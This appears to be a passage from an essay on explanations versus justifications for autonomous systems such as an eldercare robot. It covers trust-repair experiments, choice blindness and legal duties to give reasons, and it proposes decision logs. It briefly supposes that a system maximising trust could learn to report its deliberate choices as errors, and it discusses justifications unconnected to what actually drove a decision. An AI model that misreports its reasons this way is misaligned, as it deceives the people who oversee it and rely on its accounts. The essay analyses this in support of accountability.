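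Justifications can also influence how people rate qualities of a system that have nothing to do with its reasons. In the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, the presence of justifications influenced users' ratings of how easy the system was to use, although the justifications did not affect its actual ease of use.

### Defending an act that the listener condemns

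The largest experiments on robots concern conflicts between norms, where a robot can keep one norm only by breaking another. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) compared explanations of such acts with justifications. It uses "justification" to mean an account of both why the agent acted and which norms and values the action upheld. For the eldercare robot, "I warned her because she had refused her medication" would be an explanation, and adding "and protecting her from harm matters more than sparing her the intrusion" would make it a justification.

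In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for breaking a particular norm while seeing it as generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

These two judgements need different evidence. If the daughter thought the warning was pointless bullying and then learns what a missed dose could do to her mother, she has good grounds to disapprove of it less, however the robot arrived at it, because she is reassessing the act. Trusting the robot's competence means predicting its later choices, and the justification supports that prediction only if the robot chose the warning to prevent harm and will go on choosing that way. A robot that warned her mother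 because of the order of a list could offer the same justification and gain the same trust without deserving it.

People may make this inference because it usually works with other people. Someone who can say which values an action served has at least thought about those values, and often acted on them. The connection is much weaker in a machine that uses a separate program to write its justifications, or in a language model whose rationale leaves out what changed its answer.

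*Justifiability and AI*, a 2026 essay, recommends offering only normative reasons, which favour a decision, and giving up the attempt to recover motivating reasons after the fact, so as to avoid misleading people. The essay argues that people become more disillusioned with a system if they learn that its explanation was unfaithful. A justification avoids this problem because it isn't offered as an account of how the decision was made. But listeners may still take it for an explanation, since the same sentence can serve as either. To prevent this, the robot would have to add that its defence of the warning may not be the reason it gave the warning. How much people would still trust the robot after hearing this is an open question.

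Justifications do not always repair trust either. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) put people through a simulated military mission in which a human or robotic partner led the way and warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (concern for their welfare) and its integrity (adherence to principles they found acceptable). Admitting an error repaired all three ratings, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only the rating of ability. Whether the partner was human or robotic made no difference.

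This partly agrees with Phillips and Malle, since people again credited the agent with competence while holding the choice against it. The results on benevolence and integrity are less favourable. This may be because the participants themselves had borne the risk, or because an agent that says "I put the mission first" states a priority without arguing that it was the right one. If listeners forgive errors more readily than choices, a system that learns to maximise trust could learn to report its choices as errors.

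In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous acts as good, logical, normal, or serving itself or others. Which of these five framings it used had little effect on moral judgements or trust. The one exception was that people who met the robot in person held it less responsible for acts related to liberty or oppression if it described them as normal. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and found that compensation worked best. Compensation doesn't explain why the robot acted as it did, so trust can recover without any gain in understanding.

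### Accurate accounts that lower confidence

If people's trust depended on whether an explanation was true, they should trust an agent more when given a complete and accurate explanation than when given none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) partly tests this. BDI agents choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, arranged in a tree of goals and ways to achieve them. Winikoff's software takes its explanations directly from the same tree that directs the agent's behaviour.

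His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen, which is free but needs a staff card, the machine in a colleague's office, or a shop. It gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it got its own card, it gives six factors:

- it wanted coffee from the kitchen;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- the colleague, Ann, was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a borrowed one;
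- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why the agent got its own card *instead of borrowing one*, the software drops the factors that the two options have in common, which leaves only having a card and preferring to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical length of these contrastive answers stopped growing once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors.

Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 because two measures of trust disagreed, which left 104. The table shows the median trust ratings on a five-point scale.

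| | No explanation | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

Winikoff reverses the two medians for full explanations in a second passage, but the order of the groups is the same either way. People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people given full ones did (p = .009 and .042). Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people given no explanation. Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had seen no explanation were more confident that it had than people who had read the full one (p = .010 and .012).

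The evidence for contrastive answers is weaker on the other measures. People preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios, preferred the full answer in two, and had no significant preference in the rest. They rated the two kinds equally for quality and level of detail. Contrastive answers improved perceived understanding in only one scenario (p = .041), which could easily be chance given six separate tests. In one scenario where people preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may be what readers wanted to know.

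Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations put people off. That would account for the ratings, and it would mean that people can trust an agent less because of how an accurate explanation is written. People who had more general trust in technology, measured before the scenarios, also tended to trust the agents more. The correlation was 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

### Reasons with nothing in them

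The opposite test gives people a reason that contains no information, which psychologists call a *placebic* reason. In an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The requester gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush), or the empty one "because I have to make copies". The table shows how many of the 120 people agreed.

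| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but the empty reason had no effect for a large one. So people can tell the difference when they have a motive to look. A daughter worried about her mother's medication has such a motive, and she might pay more attention than a person at a photocopier. But even for the large favour, people could not check whether the requester was really in a rush, so closer attention helps a listener detect an empty reason more than a false one.

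*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty, or "placebic", explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave real explanations, placebic ones or none. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so it shows only that an empty explanation may be enough to produce similar trust.

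Some justifications reduce trust. In an experiment by Vonasch (2026), a person or robot made an offer that seemed too generous, a cookie plus two dollars, and explained that they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from a robot. They suspected hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and were less willing to accept the offer. Listeners therefore judge a reason by whether it suits the speaker. This helps them catch clumsy falsehoods, but it would also lead them to doubt a robot that truthfully said it had charged its battery because charging came first in a list.

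### Sincere defences of choices no one made

A person or a machine can justify a choice with reasons that did not produce it, without intending to deceive. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons, some citing features that the face they had actually chosen did not have. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

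A man who explains such a "choice" by the woman's earrings may be right that she has earrings and that he likes them. The earrings are a reason to prefer the photograph in his hand, but they cannot be why he chose the other one. Johansson and colleagues also compared these explanations with ones that people gave for their real choices. They found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain the two kinds were, so a listener could not have told them apart by their tone.

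The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people fill in a survey about moral principles and current issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it. Some may have been polite or had little commitment to their first answer, which would weaken the conclusion about how firmly people hold moral views. Even then, their arguments would not explain the answers they had originally given.

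An earlier study resembles the robot's ties more closely. Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. The robot would similarly cite a clause when the order of a list had settled its choice.

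These results also limit what researchers can learn by asking people how they responded to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, participants who followed a robot's moral advice said they did so for their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. None described following it blindly. They may have been right, but they too gave their reasons after choosing. To find out whether the advice influenced them, researchers would have to compare their decisions with those of similar people who received different advice or none.

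### Measuring understanding by prediction

Winikoff, like the shopping robot's evaluators, asked people whether they understood the system. A better test is to ask them to predict what the system will do next. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal had people predict a model's output for new inputs and for altered versions of inputs they had already seen. Some explanation methods made people's predictions more accurate in some tasks, but people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

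The choice of test cases matters a great deal for the eldercare robot. Suppose the published robot and a robot that always warns both justify the warning by saying that it protects the mother from harm and only slightly reduces her autonomy. The table shows what a listener who believed this justification would expect in three new cases, and what each robot would do according to the earlier calculations.

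| New case | Listener expects | Published robot | Robot that always warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is low | warn | warn | warn |
| Only a call to the nurse would protect her | call the nurse | call the nurse | warn |
| Neither a warning nor a call would protect her | do neither | seek a task | warn |

Only the second and third cases can distinguish the robots, because they remove the reason given in the justification. Until participants see further choices, they must rate both robots the same, since they have heard the same words about the same act. A study therefore needs to include those choices and record whether trust falls when the robot breaks the pattern its justification implied.

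Correct predictions can also come from the listener's own moral sense. The published robot follows ethicists' verdicts, and many people would guess its behaviour by asking what a decent carer would do. A comparison group that hears no justification would show how often such guesses are right, and a group that hears an empty justification would show whether the content helps. The test should also include cases where the robot departs from common opinion. Clause u7, for example, lets a small gain in safety outweigh any loss of autonomy, which many people would reject. Someone who correctly predicts that the robot will intrude in such a case has learned something about it that they would not have guessed from their own idea of good care.

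## What do laws and standards ask an autonomous system to explain?

A listener who doubts an agent's defence can test it against the agent's later choices, but few people see enough of those choices to do so. The law can instead require whoever runs the system to account for a decision. The table quotes five instruments that do something like this: the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its AI Act, its law on machine safety, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, and Regulation B, the US rule on what lenders must tell the people they turn down. Their drafters were not writing about the eldercare robot, but we can still ask whether its answers would meet their requirements.

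| Instrument | Operative words | What they ask for | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | how the decision came about | in force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" | both how and on what grounds, loosely | in application since August 2026, but with little to apply to |
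| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, Annex III | "what it is going to do and why" | grounds, before the action | due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | information that is "honest" and "relevant to the causes" of an action | how the decision came about | voluntary |
| Regulation B, official commentary | "the factors actually considered or scored" | the grounds on which the lender in fact acted | in force |

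### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

The GDPR right covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled what the right contains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

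An expert for the court in Vienna thought the agency should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the account. The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency might satisfy the rule by telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the actual profiling differed from what the agency had described to her, the agency also has to explain the difference.

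The word "actually" rules out a justification that is sound but has no connection with the decision. The ruling does not require the agency to give CK the means to recalculate her score. But if the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which can check it and then decides how much CK may see.

By this standard, the robot's answer about charging is incomplete, although it states a principle the robot applied and describes the duties accurately. The person must also be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The robot's arguments leave out its perceptions, so its answer would have to add that the patient had refused her medication and that the robot had already reminded her. Preferably, it would also say what the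 robot would have done if she had taken the medicine. In a tie, the answer would not meet the standard at all, because it would cite a clause when the order of a list had determined the action.

The right also belongs to the patient, not to her daughter, and a warning may be too minor to count as a significant decision. Neither point is likely to change soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act state that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

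### Article 86 and the Omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system to decide about them. Górski notes that lawmakers added it late in the drafting, which is why many papers on explainability overlook it. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure, which concerns how the decision came about, and the main elements of the decision, which could mean its grounds. Unlike the CJEU's ruling, Article 86 does not explicitly require these elements to be the ones that actually produced the decision.

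The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, likewise says that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates.

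The postponement may still leave Article 86 with almost no effect for now. The article covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, until the design of those systems changes significantly. A literal reading of these provisions lets a deployer answer a request for an explanation today by saying that Article 86 does not yet bind it, and perhaps give the same answer about the same system in 2029.

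The robot would fall outside Article 86 anyway, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but not home care. If the article did apply, an answer that named harm and autonomy would probably count as giving the main elements of the decision. The formal answer, that the effects of a warning are acceptable, probably would not, since it gives none.

### Telling people what the machine will do

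The Machinery Regulation requires certain autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Because the explanation comes before the action, no one can adjust it to fit the outcome. But it can still come after the choice, and the Regulation does not specify whether "why" means the reason that led the machine to choose the action or any good reason for it. The robot could comply by announcing, "I am going to warn her, because she has refused her medication and could come to harm."

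This duty applies only to machines whose behaviour or logic is designed to evolve by itself. The robot's principle probably does not qualify, since GenEth finished learning it before the robot used it. The Regulation's definition of operators also limits the duty. Operators are the people who run, maintain or clean a machine, which includes a nurse who supervises the robot but not obviously the patient it looks after.

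The Omnibus also removes most machinery from the direct reach of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on automatic logs, so machines of this kind will eventually have to keep records as well as announce their plans.

IEEE 7001-2021 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group of stakeholders in a system. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in another situation. For accident investigators, the levels cover recordings, and the higher ones require the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores the system's decisions as well as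 its sensor data.

The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of what the system did. An answer that only defends the action would not meet that definition, even if users found it satisfying. The robot's answer about charging comes close to level 3 when its duties determine what it does. It does not reach level 4, but that ability would be easy to add, since the robot could run its decision tree on an imagined set of perceptions and report which action ranks first.

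### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. Under Regulation B, it cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it does not have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

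The rule therefore requires the reasons that actually led to the decision, whether or not they were good ones. Officer B, who disliked the applicant's accent and never opened her file, would break the rule by citing her repayments, although Officer A could lawfully send her the same sentence. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending the regulation's provisions on discrimination and special lending programmes, but not its rules on stated reasons.

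The robot's answers would usually satisfy Regulation B, because the rule concerns factors and the harm values did affect the outcome. The clause and comparison that the robot cites might be wrong, but the rule would not require them. A tie is again different, because the robot would have to report the order of the list to comply. That answer would be true, but it would tell the daughter about as little as the age of a car tells a credit applicant.

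### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

US administrative law has the clearest rule against justifications given after the fact, set out in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on principles that it believed courts had already established for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order. The SEC later defended the order by citing its own experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this justification, even though it might have been sufficient. As Brandes quotes the decision, an agency's order must be judged on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

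The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result but this time gave its own experience as the reason. The Court upheld the order in 1947. The managers lost in both SEC decisions, so the rule does more than test whether the outcome is right.

In 1943 the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had given the discretion to the SEC, and that a court that supplied a better ground for the agency's decision would be exercising that discretion in its place. The Court gave further reasons in 2020, when it reviewed the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the country as children. According to Brandes, it held that the rule makes agencies accountable for their decisions and saves courts and opponents from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. Once an agency has given its reason for a decision, it "may elaborate later on that reason (or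 reasons) but may not provide new ones".

If the robot were a government agency, its arguments would be hard to assess. Without a record of its original reason for acting, nobody could tell whether X5, the argument that warning rules out charging, elaborates on that reason or supplies a new one.

One limit of the doctrine helps explain it. The same 1943 opinion kept the rule that an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. The appeal court can work out the answer to a question of law for itself, so the first judge's reasoning matters less. But when an agency could lawfully have decided either way, only its grounds can show whether it used its discretion properly. Similarly, the robot's principle leaves only one choice in S1 but two in a tie, where a later argument from the principle can defend either.

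Under *Chenery*, courts also check when an agency gave a reason, not whether the reason was sincere, so an agency could record a respectable reason at the time and act on another. Courts seldom ask whether the recorded reason was the real one, but in 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match the reason the Secretary of Commerce had given.

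### The case for asking for justifications

These rules focus on what really happened, but Górski wants the law to require something else. Most explanation tools serve developers, and when he and his colleagues showed the tools' output to lawyers, the lawyers did not know how to interpret it. A bank can comply with the law by sending a customer such output, even if she cannot use it, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

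Górski compares automated decisions with court judgments. No one wants to know a judge's brain activity or mood, only the facts and the law that support the judgment. A judge can't justify a ruling only by saying that an expert witness decided the matter, so a bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision only by saying that the score was too low. Although his paper is titled *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski would keep technical explanations and add a legal justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant provisions, and an argument that connects them.

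The CJEU agrees with his complaint about form, since it also rejects bare formulas. But it insists on an explanation of the actual procedure because, it held, people cannot properly contest a decision unless they can understand "the reasons which led to that decision". If CK had been given only a well-argued justification for refusing her the contract, she could have disputed every step without learning that the refusal was based on a different score from the one she had seen.

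Huang and Grote add that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case. She should least expect to find it in the justification, because the other side writes that. Górski can reply that knowing the cause would not be enough to win her case, because she also has to show that the bank was not allowed to rely on it. That is a good argument for giving her the justification as well as the cause, but not for giving her the justification instead.

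He suggests producing justifications by giving a large language model the details of the case and the output of explanation tools, then supporting it with logical rules about how the scoring system works. He admits that such models invent facts. But even a model that invented nothing could write an excellent defence of this particular refusal based on a factor that played no part in it, and rules about how the system works in general would not reveal the error.

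Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are sceptical of both kinds of account when a machine writes them. They find that giving reasons serves four purposes in law:

- it improves the decision, because someone who will have to defend it takes more care;
- it lets people challenge the decision;
- it respects the people on both sides as capable of reasoning;
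- it strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

They argue that explanations given to users of AI systems do badly on the first three and well on the fourth. A scoring model doesn't process a case more carefully because someone may later ask for reasons, yet its explanations can still make people accept the result. They conclude that a right to explanation may sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

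Their argument is strongest against opaque models. Having to give reasons puts pressure on a machine's designers, though not on the machine, and the Andersons chose a learning method partly because they would have to account for its results. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also observe that giving a legal reason typically means citing a rule broader than the decision. Clause u7 is such a rule, and someone can object to it. A robot that reports its clauses accurately could therefore serve the second purpose, while one that makes up a defence would serve only the fourth.

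How much the cause of a decision matters also depends on what happens after someone challenges it. The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision. If a nurse reviews the whole situation afresh and decides whether the patient needed a warning, the patient gets a sound decision whatever the robot's reason was. But unless someone finds out that the robot mistook a delay for a refusal, it will make the same mistake with her again.

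### Do machines face a stricter test than people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object that demands on algorithms often exceed what we ask of people. No one can inspect a loan officer's brain, and people's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable, but we still accept explanations based on what the officer believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to provide only that kind of explanation. Huang and Grote report that other critics object that a right to explanation demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science provide, and could distort how institutions work.

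One reply is that the law already tests people by what they actually did. *Chenery* applied to human commissioners, and the commentary to Regulation B limits the reasons given by lenders who rely on human judgement to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Equal treatment would therefore not excuse a machine whose stated reasons did not come from its actual decision process. The photograph experiments showed that people have poor insight into their own choices, which is a reason to check human accounts more carefully where we can. It is hard to see why it should also lower the standard for machines.

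Defenders of equal treatment have a better argument. A full record of a neural network's computation would be accurate but useless, and a readable reconstruction may be the best account anyone can give. If the law required more, it could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is right in some situations, and they discuss automated transport as an example. A reason to agree in the robot's case is that it can easily record how it reaches a decision as it makes it, which a nurse cannot do, so the requirement is stricter for the robot only because the robot can meet it.

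### What the robot would have to log

To meet both demands, the designers would need a record that explains how the robot chose and includes enough information for a critic to judge the choice. The table shows such a record for the warning in S1.

| Log entry | Content in S1 | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptions, with the sensor readings behind them | medication time, reminded, refused medication, fully charged | whether the robot had its facts right |
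| Duty values, with the branches of the decision tree that produced them | 42 whole numbers, including 1 for warning on minimising harm | what the robot took to be at stake |
| Clauses used, with each comparison in the order the sort made it | for example, warning before seeking a task, by u7 | which rules the robot applied, and to which actions |
| Tie-breaks | none | whether the duties settled the choice |
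| Versions of the principle and the decision tree | the versions running at that moment | which rules the robot had, and which cases support them |

The entry for clauses should also show whether the program stopped at the first clause that held or tested all ten. Otherwise an engineer could not tell whether a second clause would have given the same result. None of this takes much space, because six actions form fifteen pairs and even a routine that compared every pair in both directions would add only thirty lines.

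The GDPR ruling would require the robot's perceptions, which its present arguments leave out. With a record of its comparisons and tie-breaks, the robot could limit its explanation to steps that took place and report when the order of a list determined its choice. The version of the principle adds the most to the justification, because it can be traced back to the ethicists' verdicts. For each clause of the principle, the designers would need to keep the cases it covers and the negative cases that raised its bounds.

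The robot must write the log while it decides. Brandes counts timing as part of a record's fidelity because a reader cannot tell an accurate account written later from a rationalisation. The robot can give its arguments afterwards, as *Chenery* allows for elaboration, as long as each one refers to an entry in the log. If an argument relies on a comparison that the sort never made, the robot could still offer it as a defence of the choice, but should say that it is only a defence.

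A duty to keep records does not guarantee useful ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict someone's content. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule the platform applied. A language model did the coding and he checked it, so the count is only a rough guide. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability. A separate finding he cites is that when only the party under examination writes a log, no one can confirm from the log alone that nothing is missing. The robot's maker should therefore not hold the only copy. The care home or an independent recorder could receive each entry as the robot writes it.

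The log would also be a detailed medical record of someone who never asked for one, so the designers need to limit how long they keep it and who may read it. The Machinery Regulation offers a precedent by requiring some self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. For as long as the entries exist, the designers should also keep a working copy of each version of the principle and the tree. If the daughter asks in March about a warning in January, they can change "refused" to "taken" in the logged perceptions, run the January version on them, and tell her what the robot would have done. If they kept only the current version, they could tell her only what the robot would do now.
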